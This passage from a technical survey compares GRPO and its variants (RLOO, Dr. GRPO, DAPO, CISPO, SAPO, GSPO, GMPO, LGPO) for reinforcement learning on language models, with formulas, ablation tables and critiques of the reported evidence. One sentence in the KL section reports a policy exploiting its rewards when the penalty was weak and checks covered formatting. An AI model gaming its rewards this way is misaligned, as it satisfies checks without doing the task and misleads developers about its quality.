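Tajwar and colleagues compared MaxRL with GRPO and RLOO, always training on fresh samples. On a maze task with a 3-million-parameter network, GRPO with 128 attempts per maze did worse than MaxRL with 16. They also trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics prompts. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks in the main comparison. When a perfect checker picked out correct answers from repeated attempts, MaxRL was between 2.3 and 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO. With a 360-million-parameter model trained on GSM8K, GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes over the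 data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30.

These comparisons are controlled, but they come from the method's inventors and use small models. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains a model on questions the model itself generates, also divides by the mean reward. Its early exploratory runs, which were not a controlled comparison, showed no large or consistent difference between dividing by the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

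Researchers also disagree about whether $\log p$ deserves its special status. Tajwar and colleagues argue that it is the principled goal, because supervised learning maximises the log-probability of the correct label and would do so here if sampling were differentiable. In an earlier paper, Davis and Recht argue that $\log p$ is a likelihood in the usual sense only when a prompt has a single correct answer. The likelihood argument works well for a mathematics problem with one final answer, if the reasoning before it counts as a hidden intermediate step, but it is weaker for a programming task that many different programs would pass.

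### Groups that teach nothing

The arcsine result assumes very large groups, but developers often use 8 or 16 responses. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for groups of any size. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, the update from the prompt at the first step on a batch, again without the KL term, is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \sigma_r \, (\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma_r = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

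where $\bar s_+$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ over the correct responses and $\bar s_-$ is the average over the incorrect ones. To see why, note that each correct response has an advantage of $(1 - k/G)/\sigma_r$. Together the $k$ of them contribute $\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2 \sigma_r} = \sigma_r$ times $\bar s_+$, and the incorrect responses contribute the same amount with the opposite sign. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma_r^2$.

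By this formula, the update as a whole scales with $\sigma_r$, which is 0.33 for a group split 7 to 1 and 0.50 for an evenly split one. If the two contrasts $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ are equally large, the lopsided group's update is 66% as large as the even group's under GRPO, and would be 44% as large without the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives a common but only partly correct description of the division, warning that groups split 7 to 1 get inflated advantages while evenly split groups get very small ones. That is true of the one response in the minority, whose advantage is 2.65 in size, but the other seven have advantages of only 0.38.

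A group teaches nothing when its responses are all correct or all incorrect, which happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight responses, this probability is 0.8% at $p = 0.5$ but 66% at $p = 0.05$. Raising the group size to 64 cuts the probability at $p = 0.05$ to about 4%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They estimate that 44% of groups would produce no gradient with 8 responses, 32% with 16 and 17% with 64. Llama failed every attempt at 4.0% of the problems and solved 7.2% every time, and they assume that no group size would produce a gradient on these problems. That is slightly too pessimistic, because Llama would have a 27% chance of failing all 64 attempts at a problem with a true success rate of 2%.

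As the policy improves during training, more groups contain only correct answers. These groups produce no gradient, so the computation used on them is wasted. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups without a gradient and samples others in their place.

Small groups also weaken the reweighting of hard prompts, since a hard prompt gets its extra weight only when its group contains a success. With eight responses, averaging over the possible values of $k$ gives a weight of 2.5 at $p = 0.05$ and 1.9 at $p = 0.5$, compared with 4.6 and 2.0 in the large-group limit. The weight never exceeds $\sqrt{G-1}$, about 2.6 for a group of eight, and approaches it for very hard prompts. Bay and Yearick found the same effect in a simulation with success rates drawn from Big-Math. Prompts with $p$ below 0.1 or above 0.9 supplied 17.0% of the total gradient with the division and 14.3% without it, whereas the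 large-group formulas give 24.7% and 13.9%.

### How large should a group be?

Generating responses is the main cost, so developers with a fixed budget must choose between many prompts with few responses each and fewer prompts with larger groups. Two papers treat this as a problem in classical statistics. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, point out that GRPO's gradient is a U-statistic, meaning an average of some function over all pairs (or larger subsets) of a sample. Writing $s_i$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, the leave-one-out version without the division equals

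$$\frac{1}{G(G-1)} \sum_{i<j} (r_i - r_j)(s_i - s_j)$$

Statisticians have studied such averages since the 1940s. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, use the theory to write the mean squared error of a gradient estimate from $B$ prompts with $G$ responses each:

$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

The first term comes from differences between prompts. The second is the noise that would remain if the baseline were each prompt's true expected reward, and the third is the extra noise from estimating that baseline with a group average. With the total $BG$ fixed, larger groups raise the first term and lower the third. The error is smallest at

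$$G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

Gong and colleagues measured $c_3$ at between 0.91 and 1.01 times $c_2$ in five tasks partway through training, so in a group of eight the third term is about a seventh of the second. This helps explain why GRPO can work without a critic. Zhou and colleagues prove that with large groups GRPO performs as well as an algorithm that knows the true values. But that ratio is for a baseline for the whole response, so it does not measure what GRPO loses by giving every token the same advantage.

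The best group size, estimated from the measured ratios, was about 4 for converting numbers between bases, 18 for GSM8K and 24 for a set of harder mathematics problems. Zhou and colleagues had called the optimum universal, meaning that it depends on the data and the model but not on the budget or the number of training steps. In a later paper with three of the same authors, Gong and colleagues found that it also shifts during training and is often larger at the start. They re-estimate it about every 50 steps and report better results than with any fixed size they tried. A group that is somewhat too large does less harm than one that is too small by the same amount, because the third term grows quickly as $G$ approaches 1.

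### The KL term

GRPO's KL term does not quite do what its formula suggests. Averaged over the policy's own samples, $u - \log u - 1$ equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the divergence that RLHF penalises. But training uses the gradient of this expression, which is $(1-u)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. For a response of a single token, the average of that gradient is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

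The two distributions in the KL divergence are swapped. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) and *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) both reach essentially this result, but the first calls the swapped version the forward KL and the second calls it the reverse KL.

The two penalties are nearly equal while the policy is close to the reference model, but their optima can differ considerably. Suppose the reference model answers a prompt correctly 30% of the time, and training uses 0-or-1 rewards without the division. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal success rate is 54% under the intended penalty and 55% under the swapped one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal error rate is about 0.01% under the intended penalty and 6.8% under the swapped one, because the swapped penalty becomes large when the policy rarely gives responses that are likely under the reference model. Developers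 who want the intended penalty can subtract the log-ratio from the reward, as InstructGPT did. They can also use half the squared log-ratio, which *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows has the correct gradient when the samples come from the current policy.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied how the division interacts with the intended penalty. His analysis ignores clipping and assumes that each round of training finds the exact optimum for advantages computed from the previous round's policy. Leaving out the small constant in the denominator, the success probability after round $n$ satisfies

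$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}} \, \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right)$$

Without the division, the exponent would be $1/\beta$, as in the formula for $\pi^*$. Dividing by the standard deviation at least doubles it, because the standard deviation of 0-or-1 rewards never exceeds 0.5. This weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. If the reference model succeeds 20% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the optimal success rate without the division is 40%, whereas repeated rounds of Mroueh's formula settle at about 68%.

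Mroueh proves that any success rate at which this process settles is above the reference model's. He also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for one pass over GSM8K with $\beta = 0.1$, and its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate quickly reached 1 on some questions, oscillated on others, and hardly changed on questions the starting model never solved. For $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives a final success rate very close to 1 on any question the starting model sometimes solves, so it predicts the direction of training better than the success rate after one pass.

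The intended penalty has little effect on the optimal success rate at the strengths developers use. With $\beta = 0.04$, as in DeepSeekMath, the odds of success would rise by a factor of at least $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. The penalty does preserve the relative probabilities of different correct responses, and it slows the policy's movement toward the optimum.

Many later runs set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the KL penalty, because rule-based checks don't become unreliable on unfamiliar text as reward models do. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, add that this saves the memory and computation used by the reference model and may improve performance. The penalty is still needed with some checks, however. Mroueh notes that the Tülu 3 team saw the policy exploit its rewards when the penalty was weak and the checks covered constraints such as formatting,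 which a poor response can satisfy.

### A bias or a useful choice?

Liu and colleagues call the effect of dividing by the standard deviation a "question-level difficulty bias". They argue that if the goal is the expected reward, deriving the policy gradient never produces a standard deviation, so GRPO should not divide by one. Reinforcement learning code often normalises advantages over a whole batch, which scales every prompt alike, but GRPO normalises each prompt separately and so gives prompts different weights. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", divides by neither the standard deviation nor the response length. Its advantage is the same as RLOO's up to a constant.

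Experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which reached similar rewards with much shorter incorrect responses. Dr. GRPO changes both the division by the standard deviation and the division by response length, so the experiments do not test removing the standard deviation by itself. The length term is the likelier cause of the improvement, since the benefit was in length.

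Bay and Yearick describe the division as a choice of goal with some advantages, including extra weight on hard prompts. In their simulation with groups of eight, the quarter of prompts with the lowest initial success rates reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Some of that gap may be due to step size, because dividing by a number that never exceeds 0.5 at least doubles every update at a given learning rate. Each simulated prompt also had its own parameter, so improving on one never made another worse. Prompts in a language model share parameters, and the weighting should matter most when improving on one prompt makes the model worse at another.

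Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these transforms to $p$ itself. A policy that answers every prompt correctly maximises all of them, so with a flexible enough model and no KL penalty, the choice affects only how training reaches that policy. They compare the dispute to the one over which loss function is best for classification, where the answer varies by task. Their view seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence for right-or-wrong rewards. Calling GRPO's weighting a "bias" is accurate if developers want the highest average accuracy, but a team that cares more about rarely solved problems could choose to weight prompts unequally. For that goal, $\log p$ fits better than GRPO's arcsine, which gives as much extra weight to prompts the policy has almost mastered as to those it rarely solves.

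For the reward-model scores that GRPO first used, however, dividing by the standard deviation has a practical benefit, since it puts prompts with widely spread scores and prompts with narrowly spread ones on the same scale. But it also amplifies noise. If half of a group scores 0.500 and the other half 0.501, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half the answers had been wrong and half right. With 0-or-1 rewards and eight responses, the spread cannot be this small without being zero, because the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33.

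## How do the variants of GRPO differ?

Leaving out the KL term, the gradient that GRPO follows for one prompt has the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \frac{1}{N_i} \; w_{i,t} \; A_i \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, the divisor $N_i$ sets how much each token counts, and the weight $w_{i,t}$ depends on the importance ratio. In GRPO, $N_i = G|y_i|$, and $w_{i,t}$ is the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$, or zero where clipping stops the update. Most variants change one or two of these terms, or change which prompts enter the batch. Because the terms are separate, developers can combine these changes freely, and some of the best-known variants combine several.

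### The baseline

RLOO's baseline for each response is the average reward of the others in its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

In a group of eight with two correct responses, RLOO gives each correct response an advantage of $1 - 1/7 \approx 0.86$ and each incorrect one $-2/7 \approx -0.29$. The gradient stays unbiased because the baseline leaves out the response's own reward. *Back to Basics* (2024), which applies the method to RLHF, credits the estimator to a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues and compares the baseline to a parameter-free critic that is re-estimated at every step. RLOO also multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the whole response's log-probability, so it does not divide by length.

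In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to estimating the scale of the rewards from only four or eight responses. Their simplest version needs just one response per prompt, so a batch can cover more prompts. It subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch, often over a thousand responses, and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Because this baseline doesn't depend on how hard each prompt is, a correct answer to an easy prompt gets the same advantage as a correct answer to a hard one, which adds noise.

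A second version subtracts the group's mean, then divides by the batch's standard deviation. Suppose a batch holds two groups of eight responses, with one correct response in the first group and four in the second. The standard deviation of the 16 centred rewards is 0.42, so the correct response in the first group gets an advantage of 2.06 and each correct response in the second gets 1.18. These advantages have the same ratio as the centred rewards, 0.875 and 0.5. GRPO would give 2.65 and 1.00, because it divides each group by its own standard deviation.

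On a chat benchmark, Hu and colleagues' single-response version scored 46.7, compared with 46.8 for GRPO and 44.6 for RLOO, both using four responses per prompt. When a 7-billion-parameter model used Python to solve mathematics problems, the second version averaged 24.1%, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. It also used a different estimate of the KL penalty, so the gain may not come from the normalisation.

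Hu and colleagues also trained on 30 competition problems to provoke overfitting. In single attempts, GRPO solved 95% of the training problems and none of the following year's, while REINFORCE++ solved 71% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts per problem, GRPO solved 0.4% of the new problems and REINFORCE++ solved 40%. But REINFORCE++ had fitted the training problems less closely, so a GRPO run stopped at the same training accuracy would have been a fairer comparison.

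### Averaging the token losses

GRPO divides a response's summed token losses by its length, which has the same effect as dividing its advantage by its length. Suppose a group contains two wrong answers, of 100 and 1,000 tokens, each with an advantage of −0.58. GRPO penalises each token of the short answer by 0.0058 and each token of the long one by 0.00058, a tenth as much. When answers are correct, the same division gives each token of a short answer a larger reward than each token of a long one. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO encourages correct answers to be short and wrong answers to be long.

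DAPO, which ByteDance and Tsinghua University released in March 2025, divides by the total number of tokens in the group:

$$N_i = \sum_{j=1}^{G} |y_j|$$

Every token in the group then counts equally, and the 1,000-token answer receives ten times the total penalty of the 100-token one. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for the change. Very long responses often contain gibberish and repetition, which GRPO barely penalises, and long correct solutions contain reasoning that the model learns slowly under GRPO.

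Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens a response may have. Within a group, tokens have the same relative weights as under DAPO's rule, but the weights differ between groups. If one prompt's responses average 500 tokens and another's average 5,000, a token in the second group counts a tenth as much as one in the first under DAPO, but the same under Dr. GRPO. Only the constant divisor follows the gradient of the expected reward, but with it, prompts with long responses can dominate an update.

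PPO implementations divided by length before GRPO did. Liu and colleagues found the division in all five open-source implementations they checked. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every training sequence has the same length. In their experiments, responses under GRPO kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped improving, and Dr. GRPO prevented this.

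It is less clear how much this bias contributed to the long responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly from a pretrained model. On 500 mathematics questions, Liu and colleagues found that its wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters and its correct ones 4,965, compared with 1,039 and 621 for the pretrained model. Both kinds of answer grew about eightfold, whereas the length bias alone would lengthen wrong answers and shorten correct ones. The figures exclude responses cut off at the length limit, so they may understate the growth of wrong answers.

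### Clipping

GRPO inherits PPO's clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 times a token's old probability, so the upper limit restricts rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Yu and colleagues found that the tokens stopped by the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. They also found that the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell quickly under GRPO, until some groups contained nearly identical responses.

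DAPO raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 so that the probabilities of rare tokens can grow faster. A token that reaches the limit in every batch takes 10 batches to climb from a probability of 0.01 to 0.1, instead of 13. DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.8, because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

The Chinese company MiniMax found that raising the clipping limit was not enough. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on its reasoning model, words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark the point where a solution changes direction. The base model gave these words low probabilities, so they left the clipping range after the first of the 16 updates on each batch and contributed nothing to the rest.

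MiniMax's remedy, CISPO, caps the weight and keeps the gradient:

$$w_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}, \; 1 + \epsilon_{\mathrm{high}}\big)$$

The software treats this weight as a constant when it differentiates the loss. Lambert says the cap accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance. The cap also never sets a token's gradient to zero, however far the token's probability has already moved in the right direction.

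SAPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, replaces the hard limit with a smooth one. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, replace PPO's clipped expression with $\frac{4}{\tau}\,\sigma\big(\tau(\rho - 1)\big) A$, which gives the weight

$$w_{i,t} = \rho_{i,t} \; \mathrm{sech}^2\Big(\frac{\tau}{2}(\rho_{i,t} - 1)\Big)$$

The second factor is 1 when the ratio is 1 and shrinks towards zero as the ratio moves away from 1 in either direction. The temperature $\tau$ controls how fast it shrinks, and Gao and colleagues set it to 1.0 for positive advantages and 1.05 for negative ones. They want stronger damping for negative advantages because lowering one token's probability raises the probabilities of many others, most of which are irrelevant in a large vocabulary.

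The weights below show how much these rules differ. MiniMax does not report its cap for CISPO, so that column assumes DAPO's upper limit of 1.28.

| Advantage | Ratio | GRPO | DAPO | CISPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Positive | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.57 |
| Positive | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Negative | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.28 | 1.54 |
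| Negative | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.28 | 0.29 |

In the last row, a token from a bad response has become five times as likely. GRPO and DAPO correct this with a weight of 5, which can destabilise training. CISPO limits the size of the correction, and SAPO reduces it to almost nothing. For moderate ratios, SAPO allows much larger changes than GRPO, so any advantage it has may come as much from this as from its smoothness.

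MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and reports that CISPO matched DAPO's score in half as many steps. CISPO uses DAPO's token average, prompt selection and length penalty, so this comparison mostly isolates the change in clipping. The comparison with GRPO also reflects those other changes.

Gao and colleagues' evidence for unequal temperatures is harder to interpret. Training was most stable with $\tau = 1.05$ for negative advantages and least stable with 0.95, but at a ratio of 2 these settings change the weight by only about 4%. Such a large effect from such a small change could be variation between runs, and the paper does not report repeated runs.

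### One ratio for the whole response

The Qwen team had earlier moved the ratio itself from tokens to responses. GSPO, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, introduced, uses

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

$s_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO puts it in place of $\rho_{i,t}$ in the clipped expression, so all the tokens of a response share one weight, and clipping keeps or drops the whole response. Without the exponent, small changes in token probabilities would compound. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the response becomes 2.7 times as likely, but $s_i$ is only 1.001.

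The clipping range for $s_i$ has to be very narrow for the same reason. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 to 1.0004. The upper limit allows the total probability of a 1,000-token response to grow by a factor of about 1.5, and that of a 10,000-token response by a factor of about 55, so the limit on the whole response is looser for longer responses.

The main motivation was mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Zheng and colleagues found that after one update to Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of the experts selected for the same response had changed. A token's probability can then jump for reasons unrelated to the reward, which makes its ratio unreliable. The team had previously needed a technique called Routing Replay for GRPO to converge properly on these models. It stores the old policy's routing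 choices and reuses them when computing the ratios, which takes extra memory and communication. Averaging over the response makes most of the jumps cancel out.

Zheng and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for GSPO, but it is not very convincing, and the case is better made in terms of noise. They argue that an importance ratio corrects for a change of distribution only when averaged over many samples, and that GRPO has just one sample of each token. But each response is also a single sample, from an even larger set of possibilities, and GSPO's ratio is raised to the power $1/|y_i|$, so it is no longer a true importance weight.

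In the experiment, GSPO without Routing Replay reached higher training rewards and benchmark scores than GRPO with Routing Replay, using the same compute. GSPO clipped roughly a hundred times as many tokens, so it learned faster from less data. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy.

GSPO, however, can discard a whole response's gradient because of a single outlying token. If one token in 1,000 becomes three times as likely and the others don't change, $s_i$ rises to 1.0011, which is enough for GSPO to discard the gradients of all 1,000 tokens when the advantage is positive. Gao and colleagues designed SAPO partly to avoid this, by damping only the outlying token. In their experiments, which used the same model family and GSPO settings as Zheng and colleagues, GSPO's training collapsed early, as did GRPO's with Routing Replay. SAPO stayed stable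 for longer, although they say that all the methods may eventually become unstable. The same team thus found GSPO stable in one paper and unstable in another, on nearly the same task, which suggests that stability depends on details neither paper isolates.

GSPO also keeps GRPO's length bias, because differentiating $s_i$ produces a factor of $1/|y_i|$. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters more in GSPO. Under GRPO, the contributions of correct and incorrect responses roughly balance within a step, but GSPO drops whole responses and so clips far more tokens.

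*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (GMPO; Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a compromise between GSPO and GRPO. Like GSPO, it weights a response by the geometric mean of its token ratios, but it clips each token's ratio to a range of about 0.67 to 1.49 before averaging. In the example where one token becomes three times as likely, GMPO drops that token's gradient and keeps the gradients of the other 999. *One Ring to Rule Them All* (2026) generalises GRPO's arithmetic mean and GMPO's geometric mean to a family of power means.

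Zhao and colleagues tested each part of GMPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.2% |
| GMPO | 52.7% |
| GMPO, clipping whole responses | 52.6% |
| GMPO, no clipping | 52.3% |
| GMPO, no length normalisation | 52.0% |

One of the benchmarks has 30 problems with one answer each, so solving one more of them raises the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points. The four versions of GMPO differ by no more than that. GMPO's gain over GRPO is equivalent to solving about two more of these problems. The gain was larger with a stronger starting model, where GMPO scored 63.4% and GRPO scored 59.3%.

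### Which prompts stay in the batch

DAPO's dynamic sampling discards groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, and keeps generating new ones until the batch is full. If 44% of groups are uniform in this way, as Bay and Yearick estimated for groups of eight on one dataset, filling a batch takes about 1.8 times as many groups as it would without the filter.

Removing the discarded groups does not change the average direction of the first update on a batch, since they would have contributed zero, but it makes the update larger and less noisy. Dynamic sampling is therefore a change to the estimator, and its effect resembles that of a bigger batch. A plot of accuracy against training steps overstates its benefit, because each step uses more responses. Yu and colleagues say total training time hardly changed, since the slowest responses take up most of the generation time and the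 run needed fewer steps.

An alternative that takes less compute is to filter the prompts once, before training. MiniMax had a strong model attempt each mathematics problem ten times and kept only the problems it solved at least once but less than 90% of the time. Unlike dynamic sampling, this filter does not adapt as the policy improves.

DAPO also changes how training treats responses that reach the length limit. A response cut off in the middle of good reasoning would otherwise count as wrong. Yu and colleagues first excluded such responses from the loss, then added a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, adding one change at a time, and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition, averaged over 32 attempts:

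| Run | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% | |
| + excluding cut-off responses | 36% | 6 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% | 2 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% | 3 |
| + token average | 42% | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50% | 8 |

The two changes to GRPO's loss formula, the clipping limit and the token average, account for 3 of the 20 points. The rest came from handling long responses and selecting prompts. But each gain depends on the changes already in place, so adding them in a different order could have divided the 20 points differently. Yu and colleagues kept the token average despite its small gain because it made training more stable and response lengths grow more steadily.

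### When the sampling and training engines disagree

So far, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ has stood for the policy that generated the responses. In practice, two programs run that policy. An inference engine such as vLLM generates text quickly, and a training engine such as Megatron computes gradients. They hold the same weights but do the arithmetic differently, sometimes at different precision, so they assign different probabilities to the same token, which is called the training–inference mismatch.

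Zheng and colleagues note that developers usually recompute the old probabilities with the training engine. The importance ratio then starts at exactly 1 for every token, so it no longer reflects the mismatch between the two engines. But the inference engine still sampled the tokens, so the data come from a slightly different policy than the one in the formula.

The gap between the two engines' probabilities can be large enough to stop learning. MiniMax found a correlation of only about 0.9 for its model, and the reward did not rise. The team traced most of the error to very large values in the output layer. Computing that layer in 32-bit precision raised the correlation to about 0.99, and training then worked. Smaller dense models had not shown the problem. Mixture-of-experts models are more prone to it because a small numerical difference can make the router choose different experts. *Practical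 Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a case in which compressing the model's weights to speed up generation made the router do this.

When better precision is not enough or is too slow, developers can correct the gradient. Write $\mu$ for the inference engine's probability of a token and define

$$\kappa_t = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

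Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by $\min(\kappa_t, C)$ for some cap $C$. The cap works like CISPO's, but it applies to the difference between two engines instead of two versions of the policy. IcePop also multiplies the gradient by $\kappa_t$, but only when $\kappa_t$ is inside a chosen range, and sets the gradient to zero otherwise.

Suppose truncated importance sampling caps the weight at 2 and IcePop keeps tokens with $\kappa_t$ between 0.5 and 5. If the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the training engine gives it 0.20, then $\kappa_t = 10$. Truncated importance sampling gives the token a weight of 2, while IcePop drops it because it treats the gradient as unreliable when the engines disagree this much. If the inference engine's probability is 0.10 and the training engine's is 0.001, then $\kappa_t = 0.01$. Truncated importance sampling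 gives that token a weight of 0.01 and IcePop drops it, so it has almost no effect under either method. The methods therefore differ mainly on tokens to which the training engine gives a much higher probability than the inference engine does.

Score centering corrects a different consequence of the mismatch. Statisticians call $\nabla \log \pi$ the score. A baseline adds no bias when the score averages to zero, as it does over the policy's own samples but not over samples from $\mu$. With respect to the logits, the raw outputs that the model converts into probabilities, the average score over samples from $\mu$ is $\mu - \pi$ for each token in the vocabulary. A positive average advantage therefore pulls the policy towards the inference engine's distribution, and a negative one pushes it away, regardless of how individual tokens affect the reward. For example, if wrong answers tend to be longer,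 late positions in long responses can have a negative average advantage. Subtracting the average score removes this drift without reweighting the samples, which the other two corrections do. Calculating that average exactly requires the inference engine's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, not just for the chosen token.

Zheng and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that GSPO could use the inference engine's probabilities directly instead of recomputing them, since small errors should matter little once averaged over a response. But with their clipping range, a systematic difference of 0.0004 in the average log-probability per token would be enough to push a response outside the limits.

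### Is the ratio necessary?

GRPO uses the importance ratio in two ways. The ratio multiplies the gradient, to correct for responses that an older policy wrote, and it determines when clipping applies. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested the effect of removing each use separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, with two updates per batch. Removing the multiplication hardly affected stability, but training became unstable without clipping.

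Dropping the multiplication by the ratio was also harmless in DAPO, GSPO and Dr. GRPO. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) had found the same for a GSPO-style method on the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, where learning curves with and without the ratio as a weight mostly overlapped. With few updates per batch, most ratios stay close to 1, so there is little to correct. The results may not carry over to setups like MiniMax's, which makes 16 updates per batch.

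The evidence on clipping is more mixed. Without clipping, Dr. GRPO remained stable for 300 steps, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its smaller updates, and GMPO lost only 0.4 points. These experiments are not evidence against CISPO, which drops GRPO's form of clipping but still caps the ratio. When Zhang and colleagues removed clipping from GRPO, the ratio could grow without limit.

Their most surprising result is that GRPO, trained on Countdown with one update per batch as in the original DeepSeekMath run, improved at first and then collapsed within 800 steps. Adding a small KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. This should be the safest setting, since every response comes from the current policy and clipping never acts. The result comes from one small model on one puzzle, and it may have more to do with the size of the updates than with the ratio.

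Zhang and colleagues propose LGPO, which uses no ratio. It ignores any response whose average log-probability per token under the current policy exceeds −0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 0.86. They justify this with a theorem that changing a probability $p$ by a small amount $\delta$ requires a KL divergence of at least about $\delta^2 / (2p(1-p))$. For the same $\delta$, this minimum is about 25 times as large at $p = 0.99$ as at $p = 0.5$.

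But training does not move every probability by the same amount. For a fixed change $\eta$ in a token's logit, $\delta$ is roughly $p(1-p)\eta$, and the KL divergence is roughly $p(1-p)\eta^2/2$, which is smallest when $p$ is near 0 or 1. So the theorem doesn't explain why the method works.

LGPO still performed well, and it stayed stable with one update per batch. With several updates per batch, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 26.0% on four mathematics benchmarks, against 25.5% with GRPO, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 34.0%, against 33.0%. LGPO cut training time by about 18% compared with an implementation that recomputes the old probabilities.

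### What each variant changes

The table lists only differences from GRPO. CISPO takes two of its entries from DAPO, and the formulas also allow other combinations, such as GSPO's ratio with RLOO's baseline. Most of the listed methods can also use the corrections for training–inference mismatch.

| Variant | Advantage | Averaging of token losses | Ratio and limit on updates | Prompts and long responses |
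|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Mean of the other responses as baseline, no scaling | Sum over tokens | No ratio or clipping | |
| REINFORCE++ | Batch mean and standard deviation | | | |
| REINFORCE++ with group baseline | Group mean, batch standard deviation | | | |
| Dr. GRPO | No division by standard deviation | Constant divisor | | |
| DAPO | | Total tokens in the group | Upper limit of 1.28 | Mixed groups only, penalty near the length limit |
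| CISPO | | As in DAPO | Capped weight, gradient always kept | As in DAPO |
| SAPO | | | Smooth damping of each token | |
| GSPO | | | One ratio per response, clipped as a whole | |
| GMPO | | | One ratio per response, tokens clipped first | |
| LGPO | | Sum over tokens | No ratio, very likely responses dropped | |

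## Are DPO and GRPO the same method underneath?

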